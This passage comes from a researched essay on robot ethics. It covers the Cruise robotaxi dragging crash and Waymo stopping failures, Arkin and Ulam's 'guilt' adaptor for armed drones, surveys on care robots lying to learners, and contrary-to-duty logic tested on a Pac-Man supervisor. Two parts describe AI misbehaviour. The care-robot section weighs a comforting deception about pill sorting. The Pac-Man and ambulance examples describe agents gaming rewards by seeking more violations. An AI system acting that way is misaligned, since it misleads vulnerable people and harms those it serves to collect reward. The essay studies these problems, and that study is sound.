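This should prevent the old compromise between two rescues, because the robot now makes a definite choice when there is a tie. The test couldn't confirm this, because the simulated robot could reach any square on its grid in one move and so had little opportunity to waver on the way.

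Later humanoid versions also predicted the results of the robot's actions. One of them was the helper that a small software change turned against the person it was assisting. There was still little evidence from physical robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given a real robot moral principles.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street because its software chose the wrong fallback. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which published the findings with some passages redacted (Cruise, 2024).

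The woman was crossing against the signal when a Nissan driven by a human hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which was in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hit the woman, and the taxi's software did not predict that she would enter its lane |
| −0.78 seconds | She landed in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
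| −0.3 seconds | The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 seconds | The software detected something in the road and began to brake and steer |
| 0 seconds | The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 0.23 seconds | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 seconds | It began to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 seconds | Mismatched wheel speeds triggered another stop |
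| 8.8 seconds | The taxi came to rest |

The taxi detected the collision but got its location wrong. The software worked out where an impact had occurred from its record of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. The woman was lying so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.

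The taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision with a person. This was a supposedly milder side collision, so it tried to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the spot and the taxi drove on.

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

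When the software responds to a collision, it treats any unidentified object as a possible person, so the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not cause the pullover. Better image recognition alone might not have helped if the software had still placed her at the side of the vehicle.

The taxi failed to prevent the initial impact, and its fallback then caused further harm by dragging the woman. In this case the null response, staying where it first stopped, would have been much better. She would still have been badly hurt, but the taxi wouldn't have dragged her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

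Engineers call the state the taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because its stranded taxis had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

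### The recall

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an over-the-air update that changed what a vehicle did after a collision. Cruise stated that with the update the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

This was a sensible change, but there has been little opportunity to see whether it works. By the time the regulator closed the case in January 2025, Cruise had stopped doing business and none of its driving software was on public roads.

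Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes the company's estimate that a similar collision could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles before the update. Cruise's vehicles had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. A single crash can't establish the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

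### Cars that stopped in the wrong place

Staying still can also be dangerous. On 7 March 2026, a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped between the barrier arm and the tracks at a railway crossing in Texas. The taxi was empty, and a train passed without hitting it.

BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* reports Waymo's explanation that the warning lights had just begun to flash, and that the software calculated the taxi risked being hit from behind if it braked hard enough to stop before the arm. The taxi therefore braked more gently and stopped past the arm, more than 2.5 metres from the tracks, where Waymo said the train did not endanger it.

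That may have been the best of several bad options. But Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it did more testing, which suggests it wasn't entirely satisfied. The company said its cars had handled more than 300 similar crossings without a problem. Even 300 successful crossings in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1%, which is far too high where trains are involved.

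A stopped car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it. Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns* describes a Waymo taxi that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Local police had training for this and soon moved the car. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo taxis sat at intersections where the traffic lights were out, and some blocked emergency vehicles. When hundreds of cars use the same fallback at once, they can close part of a city.

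Waymo had the opposite problem in November 2026, when it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California regulators had already banned the taxis from the state's freeways. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in one of the incidents behind the ban, a taxi tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. A general instruction to stop more readily would help with the police signals but worsen the problem of blocked ambulances.

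### Graded fallbacks

One response is to give the robot several fallbacks of increasing severity. Cruise had five, which it called degraded states, for faults in the vehicle itself:

| State | Condition of the vehicle | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Carry on for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then return for repair |
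| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pull over to a safe place and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, away from high-risk places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This is better than a single emergency stop, since a car with a minor sensor fault does not need to stop on a fast road. It also limited the harm in San Francisco, where the woman's body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the taxi. Koopman notes that without this stop, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

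The stop worked by accident, though, because the software never detected a trapped person. It was also slow, taking three seconds from a low speed. Exponent calls it an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that this fallback slows the car gradually.

Graded fallbacks depend on a correct diagnosis. Cruise also graded its responses to collisions, and the taxi pulled over because the software assigned the impact the wrong grade. The five degraded states also rank only what the vehicle can still do, so a car with fully working brakes and steering scores well even if someone is underneath it.

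### Checking the fallback first

A monitor can also apply its checks to the fallback before using it. The consequence engine does this by scoring "stand still" alongside the other actions, and a safe set does it in advance by including only states from which the fallback will work.

The check can approve a harmful move if the software is wrong about its surroundings. Cruise's software could have simulated the pullover, found the road ahead clear and approved it, because it had wrongly placed the woman beside the taxi. Koopman proposes a stricter test, under which a vehicle should move after a collision only once its software has established where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. The taxi had tracked a pedestrian seconds earlier and then lost her, so it would have failed this test and stayed where it was.

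A car that can't sense what is underneath it might never pass a safety test for moving. Staying still is acceptable on a quiet street, but on a railway crossing it could kill the passengers. If moving and staying still both fail the test, the software has to choose the less dangerous one, which requires some estimate of how bad each would be.

Checking also takes time. A car at 19 miles per hour travels more than 4 metres in the half-second that the consequence engine needed for one round of simulations. Faster computers reduce that distance, but a street has many more moving objects to simulate than Winfield's arena did.

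### Asking a person

The robot can also stop and ask a remote operator what to do. Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote help after a collision is justified, even if the car blocks traffic.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact. By then it was already pulling over, because the software had waited only a twentieth of a second after the first stop. One operator later reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the taxi had waited for an instruction, that operator might well have told it not to move.

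People can misjudge the situation too. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor, based on information from the remote staff. An operator who receives a short, delayed video may know less than a passer-by on the pavement. The car also needs a safe way to wait for a remote operator, so the operator can't replace the fallback.

A blackout can also cause hundreds of cars to request help at once. If 30 operators handle 300 requests and each takes two minutes, the last cars wait 18 minutes before anyone looks at them, which is too long if one is blocking an ambulance.

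## How the ethical adaptor responds to harm

A governor can permit an attack that does more damage than predicted. The ethical adaptor then raises a number called the guilt variable. As the number grows, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, presented a prototype for military robots and expected the method to work in other fields, such as care for older people.

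Arkin and colleagues call the variable guilt, though they write that the robot has no inner sense of it. They chose the name because psychologists distinguish guilt, which concerns one bad act and can lead a person to behave better, from shame, which concerns the whole person. In the opinion survey that Arkin reported to the Army, 49% of respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot and 59% thought sympathy would be, while 75% opposed giving such a robot anger.

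### From a prediction to a disabled weapon

The adaptor works in this order:

1. Before the attack, the governor's collateral damage estimator predicts the harm.
2. The robot attacks.
3. The robot estimates the actual harm from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence.
4. The adaptor compares the two estimates for civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings.
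5. If the actual harm is greater than predicted by more than a set margin, the adaptor calculates an amount of guilt and adds it to the variable.
6. The adaptor disables every class of weapon whose threshold the variable has passed.

In symbols, step 5 begins if

d − d̂ > t

where d is the actual harm of one type, d̂ is the predicted harm and t is the margin. With a margin of zero for civilian casualties, a single unexpected casualty is enough.

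Weapons of similar destructive power belong to the same class, and the most destructive classes have the lowest thresholds. A drone might lose the use of its bombs at 50, its missiles at 80 and its chain gun at 100.

The variable can only rise during a mission, so the drone's bombs stay disabled after a bad attack even if the next ten are flawless. This is sensible, because the bad attack is evidence that the drone's predictions are unreliable, and a few good results don't show what went wrong. But if ground troops report two dead civilians and later discover that both were fighters, the bombs still stay disabled unless an operator intervenes.

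At the maximum, the adaptor disables all weapons. The drone can stay in the field and carry out reconnaissance, but it can't attack again until people review its performance or an operator overrides the adaptor. Arkin and colleagues would require that operator to accept responsibility explicitly and submit to an external review.

### The formula

The amount of guilt that the adaptor adds after an attack is

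Guilt = a(β − θ)

- β measures how bad the outcome was.
- θ is the robot's guilt threshold, which people set before the mission. The higher it is, the less guilt a given outcome adds.
- a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. It is lower for more important missions.

β is a weighted sum of four kinds of harm:

β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ

Each n is an amount of harm and each σ is its weight. τ comes from the operator, since criticism from people can also raise the variable. These are the weights in the demonstration:

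| Kind of harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

The first two rows count people. The other two count steps, such as the step from no damage to low damage.

Arkin and Ulam adapted the formula from a statistical model of human guilt that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck published in 2003. In that model, a(β − θ) is the logarithm of the odds that a person feels guilty. If a is 1, β is 3 and θ is 1, the result is 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The adaptor instead treats the result as the amount of guilt.

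This change causes a small problem when θ is larger than β, because the result is then negative. In the psychologists' model, a negative result means that the person probably doesn't feel guilty. But the adaptor adds the result to its guilt variable, which isn't allowed to decrease, so the software has to treat negative results as zero.

The operator's criticism is inside the brackets, so the scaling factor reduces it too. On a mission where a is 0.5, criticism worth 20 points adds only 10.

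### Two deaths and a damaged building

In the published demonstration, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones in the MissionLab simulator. The helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Its maximum guilt is 100, and the mission has medium military necessity, so a is 0.75.

The helicopter finds an enemy unit in the first kill zone and drops a bomb, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that the bomb has killed two noncombatants, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor treats each prediction as wrong by one step:

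0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

This is above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the second kill zone the helicopter has to use its Hellfire missiles, and again it kills more noncombatants than it predicted. The variable reaches its maximum and the adaptor disables all the weapons.

The calculation omits θ and τ, which is equivalent to setting both to zero. If θ had been 20, the first attack would have added 42.75 instead of 57.75, and the helicopter might still have been able to use its bombs.

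The first term is also odd, because zero times infinity has no defined value. In standard computer arithmetic the result is "not a number", and any test of whether it is greater than 100 returns false. A program that followed the formula literally would therefore never disable a weapon. The prototype presumably handles friendly casualties separately.

Almost all of the 77 points come from prediction errors, and the two deaths contribute 2. If the bomb had killed five people and the adaptor still counted one step, the total would have risen only from 57.75 to 60.

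The result also depends on somebody finding the bodies. Without the ground forces, the helicopter would have had data only on the building and added 18.75 points. An adaptor that relies on a drone's view from above could easily miss people killed under a collapsed roof, the deaths most important to detect.

Disabling the bombs did not prevent further deaths in the second attack, though the smaller weapon may have limited them. The restriction helps a great deal if the blast was too large, but little if the drone misidentified its target, since a missile can also kill a farmer mistaken for a fighter.

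### The discount for important missions

The demonstration uses three values of a. The same two deaths and damaged building would give these results:

| Military necessity | a | Guilt added | Identical attacks needed to pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

Arkin and colleagues explain that high-priority missions can involve significant collateral damage without adding much guilt. But the governor has already accounted for the target's importance by permitting more damage before the attack. The adaptor then counts that importance a second time by adding less guilt afterwards.

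This makes sense for keeping a robot armed when its side needs it most, but less sense for detecting bad predictions, because an estimator that failed to predict two deaths is equally unreliable no matter how important the target was.

### Harm the drone foresaw

Suppose the drone in the convoy scenario predicts that its bomb will kill three people in the taxi. The governor permits the attack, and all three die. The difference between actual and predicted casualties is zero, so step 5 never begins. The drone keeps all its weapons and can do the same thing again at the next convoy.

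The published description is ambiguous about whether foreseen deaths are meant to add to guilt. The adaptor first compares two damage estimates, and it calculates guilt only if it finds more harm than expected. Yet Arkin and colleagues also write that it counts friendly and civilian casualties "without regard to differences" between the estimates, which suggests that foreseen deaths should count.

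They add that guilt should result only from unintentional effects. This doesn't settle the matter, because under the principle of double effect the deaths in the taxi are unintentional even though the drone predicted them.

At medium military necessity, the two readings give different answers:

| | Three foreseen deaths | Three foreseen deaths and one step of unexpected damage to a building |
|---|---|---|
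| Casualties count only after a surprise | 0 | 21 |
| Casualties always count | 2.25 | 21 |

The first reading fits the order of the steps better, but it has the strange result that the three deaths count only if the bomb also damaged a building that the drone had predicted would be undamaged.

The second reading also gives deaths little weight. If each foreseen death had a weight of only 1, it would take 134 deaths at medium necessity to pass the maximum of 100 (0.75 × 134 = 100.5), 101 at low necessity and 201 at high necessity. The drone would lose the use of its bombs earlier, but possibly not until the 77th death.

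The 50-point and 25-point terms are ambiguous too. Their descriptions refer to harm beyond what military necessity allows, but the demonstration uses them for harm beyond what the robot predicted. In the worked example, the actual damage was low and the mission's military necessity was medium. If medium corresponds to the middle of the governor's table, that much damage was allowed, so both terms would be zero and the attack would add 1.5 points instead of 57.75.

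It makes sense for the adaptor to react to unexpected deaths, because they suggest that the robot's sensors or estimates are faulty, and a faulty robot should not keep using its largest bombs. A death that the robot predicted correctly doesn't suggest such a fault, so if accepting that death was wrong, the mistake lies in the governor's limits and with the people who set them.

On this view, the adaptor detects errors, and "guilt" is a misleading name for what it measures. People can feel guilty even about harm they knew they would cause, as Walzer expects of leaders who override the laws of war.

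Because the adaptor reacts only when damage is worse than predicted, it would also never react if the estimator always predicted terrible damage. For a minor target this wouldn't matter, because the governor would refuse the attack. But at the highest level of necessity, the attack would go ahead unless a prohibition applied, and the adaptor would not react to the damage.

### What Arkin and Ulam left for later

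Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders and write that nobody should use them in a real mission. They suggest that simulation or reinforcement learning could supply better values.

The choice of numbers matters a great deal near a threshold. After the first attack in the demonstration, the helicopter was 42.25 points below its maximum. Suppose its second attack exceeded the prediction for civilian casualties by one step and damaged no buildings. Six deaths would have brought the variable to 99.75, and seven would have brought it to 100.5 and disarmed the helicopter. If one entry in a table had been 52 instead of 50, the seventh death would not have disarmed it.

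The design also includes a review after the mission, in which the system would analyze what caused the guilt and could add prohibitions to the governor. After the first attack, for example, it might forbid bombs within a certain distance of civilian buildings. Arkin and Ulam had not built this part, which is a serious omission because the prototype takes away weapons without identifying why its prediction failed. Unless people correct the fault, the drone could make the same mistake on its next mission.

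The test, run entirely in simulation, confirmed that the variable rises and that the right weapons switch off. To find out whether the adaptor saves lives, researchers would have to run many missions with and without it, using an estimator that makes realistic mistakes.

Arkin and colleagues defend the adaptor on modest grounds. It makes the robot steadily less destructive when events turn out worse than expected, which they consider "better than not having provided such a mechanism at all".

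It is hard to dispute that the ethical adaptor's graded thresholds are better than letting a drone carry on bombing after two unexpected deaths. But a drone could instead disable all its weapons after the first unexpected civilian death and wait for a person to decide what to do. That rule needs no weights, and anyone can understand it. It would also disarm the drone more often, perhaps while soldiers were depending on it, and the graded thresholds are meant to avoid this. Whether the thresholds strike a better balance depends on numbers that nobody has yet worked out.

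### Moral emotions in care robots

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the work from guilt to compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse, particularly for robots that look after children or older people. He also warned that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines, and that unchecked attachment could harm those people.

He pursued the idea with Jason Borenstein, an ethicist at Georgia Tech, and Alan Wagner, who had moved to Penn State. Penn State's *Do the Right Thing* page lists a $400,000 National Science Foundation grant for a project that ran from February 2019 to January 2024.

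Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner set out the plan in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019). One of their examples is a robot that teaches an older man to sort his own pills. He keeps making mistakes and is becoming frustrated. If the robot tells him he is doing well, he may keep practising, but he may also take the wrong pills.

Ethical theories can disagree about such a lie. Utilitarianism judges it by its overall consequences, while Kant's ethics forbids lying altogether. The philosopher W. D. Ross recognised several duties, any of which can give way to a more important one. The planned robot would store similar cases, along with the action that each theory recommends. When the theories conflict, moral emotions would help the robot choose between them.

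The plan reuses the adaptor's formula, with empathy in place of guilt:

Empathy = a(β − θ)

Here β measures how strongly the situation calls for empathy, and a reflects how necessary an empathetic response is. The new system mainly estimates how the people around the robot feel, whereas the guilt variable records the robot's own bad outcomes. The new system also selects an action, while the adaptor only removes options.

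The project's published surveys collected opinions on what a robot should do, but did not test a robot that used the formula. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts. The study compared pill sorting with a low-risk case, letting a child win at Connect Four. The experts answered from the standpoint of several ethical theories.

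When the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, deception about the pills was significantly less acceptable than deception about the game, both to the public and under four of the five theories. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant under only one theory, the ethics of care. Both learners were frustrated in both comparisons, so these results show how performance affects people's judgement but not how emotion does.

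In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues ran three further surveys in early 2023, with 86, 82 and 78 usable responses. The first was about human deceivers and the other two were about robots, one using only text and the other adding videos. The second high-risk case was a swimming lesson in which the teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into deep water.

In the text survey about robots, 86% of answers opposed deception in pill sorting and 82% opposed it in the swimming lesson. Answers about the board game were much more evenly split. *What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that language models agreed with people about the high-risk cases but often disagreed with them about the low-risk ones.

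Respondents rarely mentioned the learner's emotions when they explained their answers. Nobody in any of the three surveys cited frustration as a reason in the pill-sorting case. This looks bad for a design that uses emotions to choose between ethical theories. But people don't always know or report what influences them, and the yes-or-no answers in Cruz and colleagues' data suggest that emotion did matter. These are the shares who accepted deception by a robot when the learner was doing well:

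| | Learner calm | Learner frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Older adult sorting pills, text survey | 16% | 23% |
| Older adult sorting pills, video survey | 24% | 41% |
| Child learning to swim, text survey | 39% | 15% |
| Child learning to swim, video survey | 44% | 31% |

Frustration made people more willing to let the robot deceive the older adult and less willing to let it deceive the child. The samples are small and the two situations differ in more than age, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the opposite effects are a problem for the formula, because a single frustration score that always pushed the robot towards a comforting lie would go against people's judgement in the swimming pool case, even though it would match their judgement in the pill box case.

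## Whether an unethical action can be repaired afterwards

The people a robot has already harmed may need medical care, money, an explanation or a trial, and the ethical adaptor gives them none of these.

### Five aims

A response to a wrong can have at least five aims:

- Undoing the harm returns things to how they were before.
- Compensation gives the victim something of value in place of what they lost.
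- Preventing recurrence protects the people the robot meets later.
- Restoring trust makes people willing to rely on the robot again.
- Holding someone responsible establishes who must answer for the wrong and, in some cases, punishes them.

After a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a woman in San Francisco, doctors could treat her injuries, but nobody could undo the dragging. According to press reports, Cruise agreed to pay her between $8 million and $12 million. The company's recall was meant to prevent a repeat, but it did not regain trust. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the collision, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. Cruise also admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for that report.

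### Whether an adaptor makes good the wrong

Anyone who claims that an adaptor reliably repairs a robot's wrongs has to accept four premises:

1. The adaptor detects the wrong.
2. It identifies the cause.
3. It makes a change that fits the cause.
4. That change makes good the wrong.

Suppose a robot in a nursing home has three accidents. It drops a resident's cup, which breaks. It pulls too hard while helping a woman out of bed and dislocates her shoulder. It brings a man another resident's heart tablets, and he dies that night.

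The robot can easily detect the broken cup, because a force sensor in its gripper registers the sudden loss of weight. The harm to the woman's shoulder is harder to detect, because the robot's pull may have stayed within its normal limits and, if she has dementia, she may be unable to tell anyone that it hurt. The robot may have no evidence of its part in the death. Its log records that it delivered tablets on time, and a doctor may attribute the death to old age.

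Detecting harm is also different from detecting a wrong. A frail patient can bruise during a lift that she agreed to and the robot carried out properly, and an adaptor that counted bruises would treat the lift as a fault.

Each accident has several possible causes. The cup may have slipped because it was wet, or because the rubber on the gripper had worn smooth. The robot may have misread the label on the tablets, or a pharmacist may have put them in the wrong box. Arkin's prototype can't distinguish between these causes, because he and Ulam never built the review that would analyse them.

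If the cause is unknown, the adaptor has no reliable way to choose the right change. Gripping harder keeps a wet cup from slipping but crushes a paper one. If the robot stops lifting people, it won't hurt another shoulder, but residents may stay in bed longer and develop pressure sores. Scanning a barcode on each box of tablets would catch a misread label but not the pharmacist's mistake.

Now suppose the adaptor gets all of this right. The resident still has no cup, the woman's shoulder is still out of its socket and the man is still dead. The fourth premise fails in every case, because a change to the robot's future behaviour affects only what happens next. Making good the wrong takes something else:

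| | Broken cup | Dislocated shoulder | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing the harm | Impossible, though an identical cup may do just as well | A doctor can often undo most of it | Impossible |
| Compensating the victim | Buy another cup | Pay for treatment and for the pain | Money can reach the family but not the man |
| Preventing recurrence | The adaptor may help | The adaptor may help | The adaptor may help |

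Even the cup may be irreplaceable, if the resident's late husband gave it to her.

### The missing urge to make amends

The guilt variable is based on Smits and De Boeck's psychological model of guilt. As Arkin and colleagues summarise it, the model covers a person's sense of responsibility, judgement that they broke a norm, poor opinion of themselves, worry about the act, and motivation to make restitution. The adaptor uses the model's formula to calculate the amount of guilt, but it uses the result only to disable weapons.

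Arkin and colleagues also mention a model of guilt in people who have acted on a prejudice. In that model, guilt makes a person less willing to deal with whoever they offended until they get a chance to put things right. The adaptor reproduces the loss of willingness but not its return.

Engineers could also design the software to respond when ground troops report wounded civilians after an attack. It could send the civilians' position to medics, save the drone's video for investigators and open a claim for payment. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan made condolence payments to the families of civilians they had killed, usually no more than a few thousand dollars for a death, without admitting legal fault. A program could start such a claim within seconds, but people would still have to decide on the amount and meet the family.

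### Guilt after the atrocity

LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, objects that this kind of software activates only after a weapon has committed an atrocity. He adds that few battlefield situations are identical and asks how many atrocities one robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to avoid the rest. According to LaGrandeur, Arkin concedes the point about timing but replies that the machine could still learn to avoid similar situations.

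Arkin's reply is sound for later victims. Suppose a faulty drone would kill two civilians in each of ten attacks. If the adaptor disarms the drone after the second attack, it saves 16 of those 20 people but does nothing for the four already killed.

LaGrandeur's question about numbers matters more when an army owns many robots. In the published design, each robot has its own guilt variable. Suppose 100 drones share a fault and each attack kills two people. If each drone loses its weapons only after its own second attack, 400 people die. Alerting the whole fleet after the first drone's second attack could keep the number as low as four. Cruise's recall worked more like the fleet alert, since one collision led to new software in 950 vehicles.

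LaGrandeur also criticises reducing guilt to a variable that is either true or false. This criticism doesn't apply to the adaptor Arkin and Ulam built, whose guilt variable rises by degrees, but that variable still rises only after the robot has acted.

### Chisholm's paradox

To make amends, a robot needs rules that apply only once it has done something wrong. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full. If the cabinet isn't full, the agent ought to place an order next. Similarly, drivers ought not to hit anyone, but one who does ought to stop and help.

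These rules are surprisingly hard to write in logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm demonstrated the problem in 1963 with four sentences about a man who ought to help his neighbours. This version is about the nursing-home robot:

1. The robot ought to bring Mrs Khan her noon medicine.
2. It ought to be that if the robot brings the medicine, it records the dose as given.
3. If the robot does not bring the medicine, it ought not to record the dose as given.
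4. The robot does not bring the medicine.

All four sentences can be true together, and none follows from the others. Any nurse would know that the robot should leave the record blank.

Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, reaches a different result. It adds the symbol O, meaning "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic. Let m stand for "the robot brings the medicine" and r for "the robot records the dose as given". The symbol → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The sentences become:

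1. Om
2. O(m → r)
3. ¬m → O¬r
4. ¬m

The contradiction takes three steps:

- In this logic, if m ought to be true and "if m then r" ought to be true, then r ought to be true. Sentences 1 and 2 therefore give Or, so the robot ought to record the dose.
- Sentence 4 meets the condition in sentence 3, which gives O¬r, so the robot ought not to record the dose.
- The logic doesn't allow the same thing to be both obligatory and forbidden, so Or and O¬r contradict each other.

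In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could conclude that it ought to record the dose, leave the record blank or throw the tablets away.

Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much. If sentence 2 becomes m → Or, the contradiction disappears, but sentence 2 now adds nothing. It follows from sentence 4, because a statement that begins "if m" is automatically true when m is false. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬m → ¬r) instead, it also adds nothing, because it follows from sentence 1.

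Standard deontic logic has difficulty here because it describes an ideal world, where the robot has brought the medicine. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, explain that a formal language must tolerate violations to some degree to express such rules, and that early, simple logics failed because they could not. One remedy is to attach the condition to the obligation, writing O(r | m) for "r is obligatory when m is true" and O(¬r | ¬m) for the opposite case. If the logic applies each obligation only when its condition is met, a robot that hasn't brought the medicine must leave the record blank, and the contradiction never arises.

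*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses Chisholm's problem as an example for software that checks whether a set of rules is consistent and whether a new rule adds anything to it. A person can check the problem's four sentences by hand, but a hospital that gave its robots several hundred rules would need the software.

Consistent rules can still have the wrong effect once the agent has misbehaved, so engineers also need to test them from that point on. The medicine-cabinet researchers did this by forcing a simulated agent to break its first duty, then checking whether the follow-up obligation held from there.

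### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Emery Neufeld and other computer scientists at TU Wien built a "normative supervisor" that applies contrary-to-duty rules while a program runs. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. After Pac-Man eats a special pellet, the ghosts he normally avoids become "scared", and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade this with the rule "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts".

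Before each move, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and two ghosts, along with the possible moves. It translates these into a logic in which rules can have exceptions and override one another. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, identifies the forbidden moves. The game-playing software then chooses the best of the remaining moves. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by the rules it follows and breaks, and allows only the least bad.

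The researchers compared 1,000 games with the supervisor and 1,000 without it, using software that had learned to hunt ghosts for points:

| | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the supervisor | 1.74 | 90.9% | 1,608 |
| With the supervisor | 0.04 | 90.7% | 1,210 |

Pac-Man won just as often and ate about one ghost every 23 games. Its score fell because it no longer earned points from ghosts. Nearly all the remaining violations happened when scared ghosts were so close that any move, including staying put, could result in eating one. The supervisor couldn't plan ahead to keep Pac-Man out of these situations. It was also slowest in them, taking about 46 milliseconds on average to choose the least bad move, compared with about 1 millisecond for an ordinary check.

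The researchers then added a contrary-to-duty rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must be standing still. They replayed a recorded moment in which every action was forbidden. Going east or west now broke both rules, while stopping broke only the original one, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

The supervisor therefore gave a sensible instruction in a situation where standard deontic logic can produce a contradiction. But this was one moment from one game, and the rule to stand still covered only how to commit the violation, not how to make amends to the ghost afterwards.

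A rule about making amends also requires a memory of the violation. In another experiment, the supervisor kept a permanent record once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, and the rules then permitted Pac-Man to eat any number of further ghosts. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the prohibition 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain prohibition. The researchers think the software learned from the extra points and therefore more often got into positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost.

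This result matters for designing robots that make amends, because a robot that earned points for calling ambulances might learn to knock people over so that it could call more of them.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, avoid this by taking points from the agent when it breaks a rule and giving it none for obeying. They show that the method can handle contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a robot that hit someone would lose points once, and would lose them again if it drove off instead of calling for help.

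The robot still treats a violation as a penalty to weigh against possible gains. If it loses 10 points for knocking someone over and gains 12 for taking a short cut through a crowd, it scores higher by taking the short cut, even if it knocks someone over. Engineers can raise the penalty, but to set it high enough they have to know in advance how much the robot could gain.

### What a robot can reverse

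A computer can often undo a mistake, for example by restoring a deleted file from a copy. Engineers call this a rollback and have tried to give robots something similar. In the supervisory layer that Qin and colleagues tested in simulation, each skill has a label showing whether and how the robot can reverse it. To reverse picking up an object, the robot lets go and pulls its arm back. When an action fails, the layer can reverse it, try again, switch to a safer mode or ask a person to take over.

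The simulated robot recovered from 90.7% of its failures, but its rollbacks succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Qin and colleagues explain that some skills, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to reverse. For reversible skills, each rollback attempt succeeds 88% to 92% of the time. If the typical rate is 90%, only about 59% of the cases could have involved a reversible skill.

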